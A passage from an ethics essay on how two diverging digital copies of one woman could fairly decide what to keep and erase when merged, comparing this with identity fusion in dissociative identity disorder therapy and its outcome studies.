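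A veto on the whole plan works only before the merge, and only if refusing leaves a copy with a tolerable life of her own. Ethicists have discussed similar problems for people with biological brains. Danaher and Nyholm (2021), in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?*, ask whether people should merge minds at all. Zohny and Savulescu (2024), in *When Two Become One*, consider patients who have linked their brains electronically. Zohny and Savulescu see no obvious reason why a patient who wants a "divorce" should have to go on sharing her experiences, though they would still weigh the other patient's interests. Linked patients can separate because both still exist, but after a full merge there is no separate B to ask for a divorce, so her refusal has to count beforehand.

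The veto also does not protect outsiders. If A and B both wanted to erase the memory of the fraud, the partner would have no say.

### Voting and bargaining

Two copies who disagree can't settle anything by majority vote. Three or more can, but two out of three could vote to erase everything the third had become. Voting on each belief separately can also leave the merged mind with inconsistent beliefs, and a copy who expects to lose can duplicate herself to gain votes.

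Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, describes an AI that divides into a thousand copies on Tuesday and recombines on Wednesday with all their memories. If each copy has a vote in public elections, the AI can gain votes by dividing just before polling day. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Copies voting on what a merge should delete could agree that any duplicate made after somebody proposed the merge shares the vote of the copy she came from, so that last-minute duplication adds no votes. This rule would become unfair if the negotiations lasted for years and the duplicates had built lives of their own.

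Bargaining takes account of how much each copy cares, which a simple vote doesn't. Suppose the engineers offer three plans, and A and B each score them out of 10:

| Plan | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Mostly A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Mostly B | 3 | 10 | 13 |

If the engineers choose the plan with the highest total, they will choose "mostly B". But A would refuse this plan, because it is worth 3 to her and staying separate is worth 4. B would refuse "mostly A" for the same reason. Only the balanced plan is better for both of them than staying separate.

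The total is also easy to manipulate. If A scored everything out of 20, all her numbers would double and "mostly A" would win with 22, even though only her scale had changed. Her comparison between a plan and staying separate would be the same on either scale.

In an ordinary negotiation, B could offer to pay A to accept "mostly B", since B gains so much from it. Here, the money would end up in the merged Ines's account along with everything else. But B could still offer something that A cares about for its own sake, such as paying for the sister's care before the merge. If that made the plan worth 6 instead of 3 to A, and 8 instead of 10 to B, each would do at least as well as under the balanced plan. A fixed list of plans may therefore leave out the best agreement.

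When several plans are better for both copies than staying separate, the copies need a way to choose among them. The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the two sides' gains over having no agreement and choosing the plan with the largest product. With the scores above, only the balanced plan gives both copies a gain, 2 each, so the rule selects it with a product of 4. Now suppose the owner of A's computer threatens to cut A's running time, so that staying separate is worth only 1 to her. The balanced plan now gives gains of 5 and 2, for a product of 10, while "Mostly B" gives gains of 2 and 6, for a product of 12. Nash's rule therefore selects "Mostly B", which A would have refused before the threat.

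Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them, partly because threats and extortion can make sense for each side even though they leave everyone worse off. A and B should therefore score "no merge" as if nobody had threatened them. They might also bluff about how much they value their independence, though each knows from 40 years' experience how Ines bluffs.

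### Letting the receiving copy choose

If the engineers plan to add B's memories to A's running mind, they could let A choose which ones to take. In the fictional Post-Self stories, people live in a computer system and copy themselves. According to Post-Self Wiki's *Forking*, the copy decides whether to merge back, and the mind it came from can then accept all the copy's memories or pick among them. Conflicts arise when the two saw the same event differently, or have grown so far apart that they interpret it differently. One character keeps 108 copies of herself and reconciles them daily, so they have little time to grow apart.

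This is a sensible convention for a copy who has spent an afternoon answering letters. The mind that takes in the memories has to live with them, and the copy loses very little if some are deleted. The merged mind may also be more coherent if one person makes all the choices than if two people bargain over them.

Letting A choose alone is much worse for B after 100 days. B would have to agree to the merge before knowing what A would keep, and she would no longer exist separately by the time she could object. A would also be judging her own case, and might delete B's opinion of her as naive, or keep the firm's money but delete the memory of where it came from. To choose fairly, she would have to look through B's memories, including any that other people had asked B to keep private. B could reduce these dangers by listing what A must accept, but then A would no longer be choosing alone.

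### Asking the merged mind afterwards

The merged Ines has a claim that neither copy has, because she will live with the result for the rest of her life. If she remembers both sides, she can also compare them better than A or B could. So perhaps the engineers should do what seems best and ask for her approval later.

The trouble is that the deletion helped to make the mind that approves of it. Suppose that half of all proposed deletions of values are good and half are bad. Merged minds later approve 95% of the good ones, but also 90% of the bad ones, because these too removed most of the reasons for complaint. An approval then raises the chance that a deletion was good from 50% to only 51%. An objection is more informative. Since merged minds object to 10% of the bad deletions and 5% of the good ones, an objection raises the chance that the deletion was bad to 67%. (These rates are invented,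 and for something like a taste for coffee, approval would tell us much more.)

Zohny and Savulescu describe a patient with Parkinson's disease who agrees to have electrodes stimulate her brain and states in advance that the treatment must preserve her personality. It relieves her tremor, but she becomes more impulsive and takes up new interests. When doctors offer an adjustment that might reverse these changes, she refuses because she likes who she has become. Zohny and Savulescu think advance directives are poorly suited to such cases. Following her directive would mean changing a competent woman's brain against her will. But her refusal doesn't show that the treatment succeeded by the standards she had when she agreed to it.

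The merged Ines is in a similar position. It is largely up to her whether to restore something now, provided that nobody else has a claim on it. But her satisfaction doesn't settle whether the engineers should have deleted it. If it did, a firm that wanted a compliant Ines could do whatever it liked to A and B, as long as the merged Ines was grateful afterwards.

Another possibility is to give the merged mind a share of the decision before she exists. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew discusses choices that may change what a person values, such as adopting a child. He argues that a person making such a choice should treat their past, present and future selves as a collective and take a weighted average of what those selves value. For Ines, the collective could include the original, both copies and the merged mind.

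The invented scores for deleting A's patience are 8 for a life of caring and 3 for business by her present standards, but 2 and 9 by her later ones. With equal weights, caring averages 5 and business averages 6, so her patience is deleted. She keeps it only if her present values get more than 7/12 of the weight, or about 58%. Even if the two sets of scores shared a unit, the engineers could influence the result by making the later Ines more enthusiastic. If she valued business at 20 instead of 9, A's present values would need more than 78% of the weight to save her patience. A future self may deserve some weight, but the people who design her values shouldn't be able to increase it.

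### An outside body

The partner, the sister and the friend's son all have something at stake, but none of them is part of Ines. A court or ethics committee could hear them, and could also protect the copies from each other and from whoever owns the computers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could secretly imprison, alter or kill a digital mind on a privately owned computer, and suggest that such minds may need something like child protection services.

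An inspector would have to see a great deal of private material. Bostrom and Shulman propose using a digital mind with full access, which would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of the inspection. A modified version might work for A's secret: the inspector could read it, report only that it might matter to somebody's health, and forget the rest. Everyone would need a way to check that the inspector had really forgotten and that its report didn't reveal the secret.

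A rule that requires a fair procedure should also specify who runs it. Of the 627 clauses that Ricaud and Galushko collected, 86 dealt with ending an agent. Only 18 of these specified who may do it, and 27 required due process or some kind of judgment without specifying who would judge. Ricaud and Galushko add that the format of the debate may have left little room for such details. Still, if A's contract promised her "due process" without naming a court, the owner of the computer would probably decide.

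Outside bodies have their own interests, and the power to change what people think would tempt them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that governments could instil loyalty in easily modified minds. A committee might, for example, classify B's disrespect for committees as cruelty and delete it.

It is safer to let an outside body delay or block deletions than to let it order them. Ines can apply again if it wrongly blocks the deletion of a memory, but a memory deleted on a wrongful order may be impossible to recover. Blocking can still do harm, since B's staff would suffer if the committee blocked the deletion of her cruelty. But there are usually other ways to protect them, such as taking away her authority over staff, and a committee should have to try these before it changes what she is like.

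### Pressure and forced merging

A copy's agreement means little if it has no acceptable way to refuse. Schwitzgebel considers having the copies of a dividing AI split one person's share of public benefits, so that they couldn't collect more by multiplying. Copies who wanted independent lives would then have to either be poor and underrepresented or merge, and he says merging "might resemble a death sentence".

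Suppose two copies, A and B, together receive 1,000 a month and each costs 600 to run. One of them must stop or they must merge. Nobody has ordered them to do either, but they aren't free to refuse both. A better rule would give a full share to each copy who had lived apart for some time, and limit how often anyone could make new copies.

Employers can apply pressure too. Sotala and Valpola ask whether society should restrict merging if minds willing to merge get a large advantage in the labour market. A successful digital worker could buy more computing power or sell employers the right to copy her, so minds with even a small advantage could multiply quickly. They suggest that minds indifferent to preserving their own identity might come to dominate. Almost everyone would then agree to merge, but only because those who refused had left few copies. They also doubt that a ban would work if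 the advantages were large and enforcement was difficult.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent can't reliably protect digital minds, even very intelligent ones, if somebody has engineered the consent. One way to engineer it is to test sales pitches on copies. Suppose each pitch has a 2% chance of persuading B to merge on bad terms. A firm that tries 200 different pitches on 200 copies of her has about a 98% chance that at least one will work, if the outcomes are independent. It can then use that pitch on the B whose signature counts. She may understand every word and feel no pressure, but her agreement shows only that the firm tried enough pitches. Whoever checks her consent should therefore find out how many other copies the firm asked and what they answered.

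The merging process can also affect consent. In Zohny and Savulescu's example, Sarah and her partner can influence each other's moods with weak electrical stimulation of the brain. Whenever she starts to question the relationship, he makes her feel more attached to him, and she mistakes the feeling for her own. Zohny and Savulescu also imagine one mind in a merged pair preventing the other from controlling what the pair says and does. If engineers connect A and B gradually, A's wish to continue could similarly start to overwhelm B's doubts. B should give or refuse her final consent before the connection begins, and the software should record every influence on her. Zohny and Savulescu note that such records could make this kind of control easier to prove than it is in an ordinary abusive relationship.

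Sotala and Valpola ask whether merging somebody by force would be murder, and leave the question open. Some theories of survival imply that it would be, while others imply that both copies would live on in the merged mind. But even if B survived, someone would have opened her private thoughts to another mind, ended her separate life and edited her character without her permission. Each of these would be a serious wrong.

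The right answer is less clear if Ines agreed, before the copying, that her copies would merge after 100 days. B remembers agreeing, and A may have made plans that rely on it. But courts are generally unwilling to force people to perform personal services they have promised, and order them to pay compensation instead. Merging is far more intimate than any job, so if B changes her mind, A may deserve compensation, but she shouldn't be able to have B merged against her will.

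### Safeguards before anything is erased

Whoever decides will sometimes be wrong, so the engineers should make mistakes easier to notice and to reverse. Four safeguards would each do part of this:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | One copy dominating the merged mind | Anything the engineers left out entirely |
| Waiting period | Regrets, and claims that arrive late | A loss that removes the wish to reverse it |
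| Trial merge | Confusion, or traits that combine badly | Harm that appears after the trial ends |
| Saved-state veto | Changes that the merged mind no longer has the values to object to | Benefits that the earlier mind can't appreciate |

Provenance labels would let somebody count how many traits came from each copy. If A and B had agreed to contribute equally, and the labels showed that 80 of 100 recently acquired traits came from A, B's representative could ask why. The count would be rough, since one trait can matter more than twenty others and a blended trait has two sources. The labels would also cover only the traits the engineers kept, so the engineers would need to keep a list of deletions as well, and somebody other than the merged Ines should have a copy of it.

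During a waiting period, the engineers would switch off an unwanted memory or trait but keep it in storage. The right length depends on how long other people take to come forward. If a tenth of the remaining claimants come forward each month, a one-year wait catches 72% of all claimants and a two-year wait catches 92%. But a longer wait isn't always better, because it gives thieves more time to steal stored secrets. The merged Ines also shouldn't be able to end the wait early on her own, because a deletion may have made her indifferent to the people the wait is meant to protect.

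A trial merge would let A and B judge the result by the values they might lose, which is an advantage over asking the merged mind afterwards. They would still exist because the engineers would use spare copies. They could see whether the trial Ines was kind to the sister and seemed at ease with herself. A month may be too short to find out, and A and B would keep changing during that time.

They would also have to decide what happens if the trial Ines wants to go on living. If A and B let her, they have added a person instead of merging. If they accept her as the merged mind, the A and B who were watching must end or merge into her. The engineers shouldn't begin a trial until they can offer her a decent future, because she can't consent before she exists, and once she exists, her agreement to end might be no freer than B's.

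Bostrom and Shulman propose a saved-state veto, which is the most direct check on a merged mind that has lost the values it would need to object. A year after the merge, the engineers could start up the saved A, let her spend a week with the merged Ines, and ask whether the deletion had gone too far. Her old values make her useful as a judge, but they might also lead her to reject an improvement. B's saved state would still be distrustful and might veto everything.

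The saved A would also have a personal stake in the answer. If a veto restores her to life and an approval means the engineers switch her off again, she has a strong reason to veto. To remove that incentive, the engineers would have to promise her the same future whichever answer she gave.

Waking saved copies might raise serious moral problems. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If the engineers woke A from the same saved state every month, they would create twelve women in a year, each with a claim to decent treatment and no memory of the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of a ban on reloading saved copies that objected to being reloaded. A and B should therefore say before the merge whether anyone may wake them, for what purpose and for how long. Even if A agrees, the woman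 who wakes may change her mind and ask to keep running.

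## The fusion of identities in dissociative identity disorder

A form of psychotherapy is the nearest thing to a merge that anyone has tried. People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, experience themselves as two or more identities that take turns controlling what they do. The identities can differ in name, age, memories and tastes. Some therapists help patients bring their identities together, and some patients have described what that is like.

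Clinicians disagree about what the disorder is. The treatment guidelines of the International Society for the Study of Trauma and Dissociation (ISSTD, 2011) favour a trauma model, in which overwhelming experiences in early childhood prevent some children from developing a unified sense of self. In the rival sociocognitive model, therapists and the media lead suggestible people who already have a mental disorder to attribute their symptoms to separate identities. In *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Roepke, Priebe and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research and concluded that the diagnosis is insufficiently validated. They think better-studied conditions, such as complex post-traumatic stress disorder, already cover the dissociative symptoms.

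The dispute affects how much there is to join when identities fuse. Patients often say that one identity can't remember what another did, but according to Roepke and colleagues, most experiments have failed to confirm this. The guidelines describe studies in which patients listened to an account of a trauma that only one of their identities regarded as her own memory. Pulse and blood flow in the brain differed depending on which identity was listening, but not when the memory was neutral. So the identities may differ less in what they can remember than in which memories they accept as their own. A and B do differ in what they can remember, because B's brain holds no trace of the bedside until the engineers put one there.

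### How therapists prepare a fusion

The guidelines use "integration" for the whole process of undoing the patient's dividedness, which starts long before any identities join and continues afterwards. "Fusion" is the moment when two or more identities feel themselves come together and lose all sense of being separate. "Final fusion" is the point when the patient stops experiencing herself as several identities and becomes one self.

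Treatment usually has three stages. The therapist first helps the patient become safe and stable, then works through the traumatic memories with her, and only then concentrates on joining the identities. An article in Trauma Psychology News (2019) likewise puts cooperation between the identities first. They have to learn about each other and settle their conflicts while they are still separate.

ISSTD advises therapists not to favour any identity or tell a patient to get rid of one, however unpleasant. A therapist may help the patient resist a destructive identity, but should treat each identity as an attempt to cope with something. In *When Parts Begin to Merge*, the psychologist Adrian Fletcher, who has the disorder, describes an identity called Maria, who is bossy and aggressive and was needed as a protector when Fletcher was young. An engineer who saw only the aggression might have deleted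 it. Clinicians try to find out what the aggression was for and let the patient keep the ability to protect herself.

Much of the resistance among a patient's identities, and of the fear of change, can remain after years of treatment. In TOP DD, a six-year study of patients with dissociative disorders, therapists rated how much stress each patient suffered from these two sources. The therapists who answered the last survey had already treated their patients for an average of 6.5 years when the study began. *Six-year follow-up of the treatment of patients with dissociative disorders study* (Myrick, Webermann and colleagues, 2017) reports that the average rating fell from 6.0 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale between the six-month survey and the last one. The two averages cover different numbers of patients (26 and 50), so the fall may partly reflect which patients were included.

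Treatment continues after final fusion. According to ISSTD, a patient may have to learn her new pain threshold, settle on a single age, and learn to make full use of an ability that only one identity used to have. Similarly, the merged Ines might wake up with B's memories of negotiating contracts but still need practice before she could negotiate like B.

### What patients say they keep and lose

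Fletcher writes that integration involves "both grief and growth", and that it can be overwhelming when memories and feelings that different identities held separately begin to coexist. One might predict roughly the same for Ines. B has never grieved for the friend, and after the merge A's grief would reach her all at once. A therapist would try to spread the grief out over months.

Sarah Olson, who integrated more than fifty identities, told HealthyPlace's *Dissociative Identity Disorder* programme that integration doesn't heal your life instantly. She said you still have to deal with past abuse and ordinary problems, but from one point of view. Another patient wrote for HealthyPlace that she had feared integration would make her identities go away. She came to see this fear as part of the disorder, because it assumed that her identities were separate beings.

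Others report a loss. Institute for Creative Mindfulness' *EMDR Therapists with Lived Experience of Dissociation and/or Plurality Speak* collects statements from people, many of them therapists, who live as several identities. One contributor, Sandra Johnson, has integrated several identities but decided with her therapist to stop while two remained. She needs both to manage her life, and she denies that people keep all their identities' knowledge, skills and talents when they fuse. A group of about fifteen identities who write as the Garden System had one fusion between two of them and found it "more of a loss of self".

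The reliability of both kinds of report is hard to assess. People who disliked an early fusion are more likely to stop, so those who reach final fusion are probably the ones it suited. They may also fail to notice what is missing. A skill that seems lost might only need the practice that the guidelines recommend. Nobody seems to have tested patients' abilities before and after a fusion, which would be the obvious way to find out.

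### How many patients fuse, and for how long

The most encouraging figures come from the psychiatrist Richard Kluft's *Treatment of Multiple Personality Disorder* (1984), which describes 33 patients he reassessed at least 27 months after they seemed to have fused. Two again had separate identities that took control, six had some inner division left, and 25 had none. But Kluft included only patients who had already fused, so his figures don't show how many get that far. And what looks like the final fusion usually isn't the last one, according to a 2006 clinical textbook cited in Power to the Plurals' *The difference between integration (final) fusion unification blending merging*, a page on an advocacy site.

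Ellason and Ross (1997), in *Two-year follow-up of inpatients with dissociative identity disorder*, tried to trace 135 hospital patients after two years and reassessed 54. These patients had improved a great deal, and those whose identities had integrated had improved significantly more than the rest. Powell and Howell replied, in *Treatment Outcome for Dissociative Identity Disorder*, that integration might not have caused the greater improvement, because the less ill patients may have been the ones who could integrate. In a subset of 30 patients, the eight who had integrated took an average of 2.3 psychiatric medications, while the other 22 took 4.5. In *Dr. Ross and Ms. Ellason Reply*, Ross and Ellason accepted most of the criticisms. They had no control group and had recruited patients at their worst, when many would have improved anyway.

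The longest follow-up, by Coons and Bowman, lasted ten years. *Measuring fragmentation in dissociative identity disorder* cites it as evidence that integration can last for more than a decade, but only 12 of the 25 patients supplied data. Six of those 12 had fully integrated at some point, and two of the six later split again. The two teenagers in the group integrated within two years, and the older patients took considerably longer. This would fit the idea that long-established separateness is harder to undo. If so, Ines would have a reason not to wait 20 years, but two teenagers are very weak evidence.

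The much larger TOP DD study began with about 280 patients, but only 102 therapists answered the six-year survey. Of their patients, 63 were still in treatment and 39 had left. Ten of the 39 had finished treatment successfully, five with full integration and five without it. Most of the others had left because of practical problems, such as moving house or running out of money, or because they gave up on the treatment.

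| Study | Patients with follow-up data | Reached full fusion | Split again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kluft | 33, all apparently fused | 33 | 2 |
| Ellason and Ross | 54 of 135 | 8 in a subset of 30 | Unknown |
| Coons and Bowman | 12 of 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Myrick and colleagues | 39 who had left treatment | 5 | Unknown |

Opponents of fusion, including Power to the Plurals and one of the Institute for Creative Mindfulness contributors, often quote 12.8% (five out of 39) as its success rate. Neither this figure nor 4.9% (five out of all 102 patients) is a success rate, because some patients were still in treatment, including 18 whose therapists placed them in the last stage. ISSTD estimates from three earlier studies that between 16.7% and 33% of patients reach final fusion. Even that estimate depends on how researchers treat the patients they can't find. Coons and Bowman's six are half of the patients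 who reported back but only about a quarter of those who started.

Most patients in these studies didn't fuse. Of the fused patients whom researchers followed, most stayed fused, but some didn't. Nobody has counted how many patients turn fusion down because they prefer cooperation. The five TOP DD patients who finished without full integration may have chosen that result or may have got no further. But as many patients finished treatment successfully without fusing as after fusing, and this supports the opponents of fusion better than the 12.8% figure does.

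Later research hasn't shown whether fusion itself helps. In *Dispelling Myths About Dissociative Identity Disorder Treatment*, Brand, Loewenstein and Spiegel (2014) cite patients' improvement in staged therapy to counter claims that treatment is harmful. A 2026 review, *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*, finds that more integrated patients have milder depression and post-traumatic stress, but this is the same kind of correlation that Powell and Howell questioned. Roepke and colleagues found two randomized trials that included patients with the disorder. Both tested help with managing emotions, which belongs to the first stage of treatment, and not fusion. Only one showed any benefit. ISSTD still offers professionals the 2011 guidelines, and Roepke and colleagues say that no evidence-based guideline exists anywhere.

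### Whether an identity can have a claim against fusion

If each identity is a person, a therapist who fuses two of them might be doing something terrible. The legal scholar Elyn Saks raised this question in the 1990s, and the philosopher Tim Bayne developed it in an argument that the Overcoming Bias post *Is Curing Sybil Murder* quotes at length. Bayne assumes that each identity is a distinct centre of experience, thought and agency, and that having the right psychological properties is enough to give a being full moral status, including a right to go on existing. In restoration therapy, the therapist makes one identity the sole owner of the body. On Bayne's assumptions, this eliminates the others, usually against their will, and is about as serious as murder. Enforced integration, which fuses the identities, seems less wrong to him because it isn't clear that it eliminates anyone. But he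 still finds it deeply problematic, and thinks that it comes closer to elimination as the number of identities increases, since each of two identities might make up half of the result, while each of fifty might hardly be noticeable in it.

Most people find it absurd to call therapists killers. Bayne doesn't draw that conclusion either, but he thinks its absurdity should worry philosophers who base moral status on psychology alone. Others are readier to accept his first assumption. *Multiple Personhood in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, argues that there is some reason to believe that two or more moral persons can sometimes share one brain and body. The ISSTD rejects this and tells therapists to regard the patient as one whole person and to hold her responsible for whatever any identity does, even if she can't remember it. Saks, by contrast, thought that a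 defendant should generally be excused from criminal responsibility unless all of her identities had gone along with the crime.

*Personal Identity, Multiple Personality Disorder, and Moral Personhood* (Matthews, 1998) uses integration therapy to separate the metaphysical concept of a person from the moral one. This allows a position between Bayne's and ISSTD's. A patient could be metaphysically a single person throughout, and an identity's wish not to fuse could still deserve some moral weight.

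Therapists can decide how hard to press for fusion without settling these questions. ISSTD recommends that treatment move patients towards better integrated functioning whenever possible. It cites Kluft's opinion that final fusion is the most stable outcome, and warns that patients who settle for cooperation between their identities may be more likely to relapse under stress. But it also accepts that many patients can't fuse or don't want to.

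People who prefer to remain multiple tend to object more to therapists who treat fusion as the only way to be well than to fusion itself. One of the Institute for Creative Mindfulness contributors would ask such a therapist to refer her to someone else. Another says that insisting on fusion denies patients the right to set their own goals and makes those who can't fuse feel permanently defective. She would be happy with either result, as long as she functions well.

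A therapist can reasonably explain why she thinks fusion is safer, but given how weak the evidence is, it is hard to see how she could justify making it a condition of treatment. Roepke and colleagues, by contrast, worry that therapists who encourage patients to elaborate their identities may make the disorder worse. If they are right, asking each identity to sign its own consent form would be a bad idea. But a therapist can respect a refusal without deciding how many people are refusing, because an ordinary competent patient may also decline an unproven treatment.

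### How far the comparison goes

Bayne's argument applies better to A and B than to the patients he had in mind. Clinicians dispute whether two identities in one brain are distinct centres of experience. If uploads are conscious, A and B clearly are distinct centres, because they run separately and each could carry on without the other. They also have less to gain from fusing, since they don't have to share a body with somebody who may take it over at any moment.

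The identities are not copies either. On the trauma model, they did not come from a unified mind that broke into pieces, so nothing corresponds to the original Ines. A and B share 40 years of life and trust each other at least as much as Ines trusted herself, whereas identities form in a person who was severely abused and often start out afraid of each other or hostile. They may therefore be much more reluctant to fuse than A and B would be, and how well they fuse is poor evidence of how hard it would be to merge two healthy copies.

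The patients also can't tell B whether she would survive the merge. Olson remembers being more than fifty former identities, but her one brain never stopped working, so theories of survival that conflict about the merge can all imply that she still exists. She would have these memories whichever theory is true.

An identity in therapy also has more power to refuse than B does. Psychotherapy depends on the patient's cooperation, so an identity that doesn't want to fuse can hold up the process for years, and the therapist has to find out what it is afraid of. If B refused, the engineers could switch her off and merge her that night. If they also deleted her objections, the merged Ines might not know there had been any.
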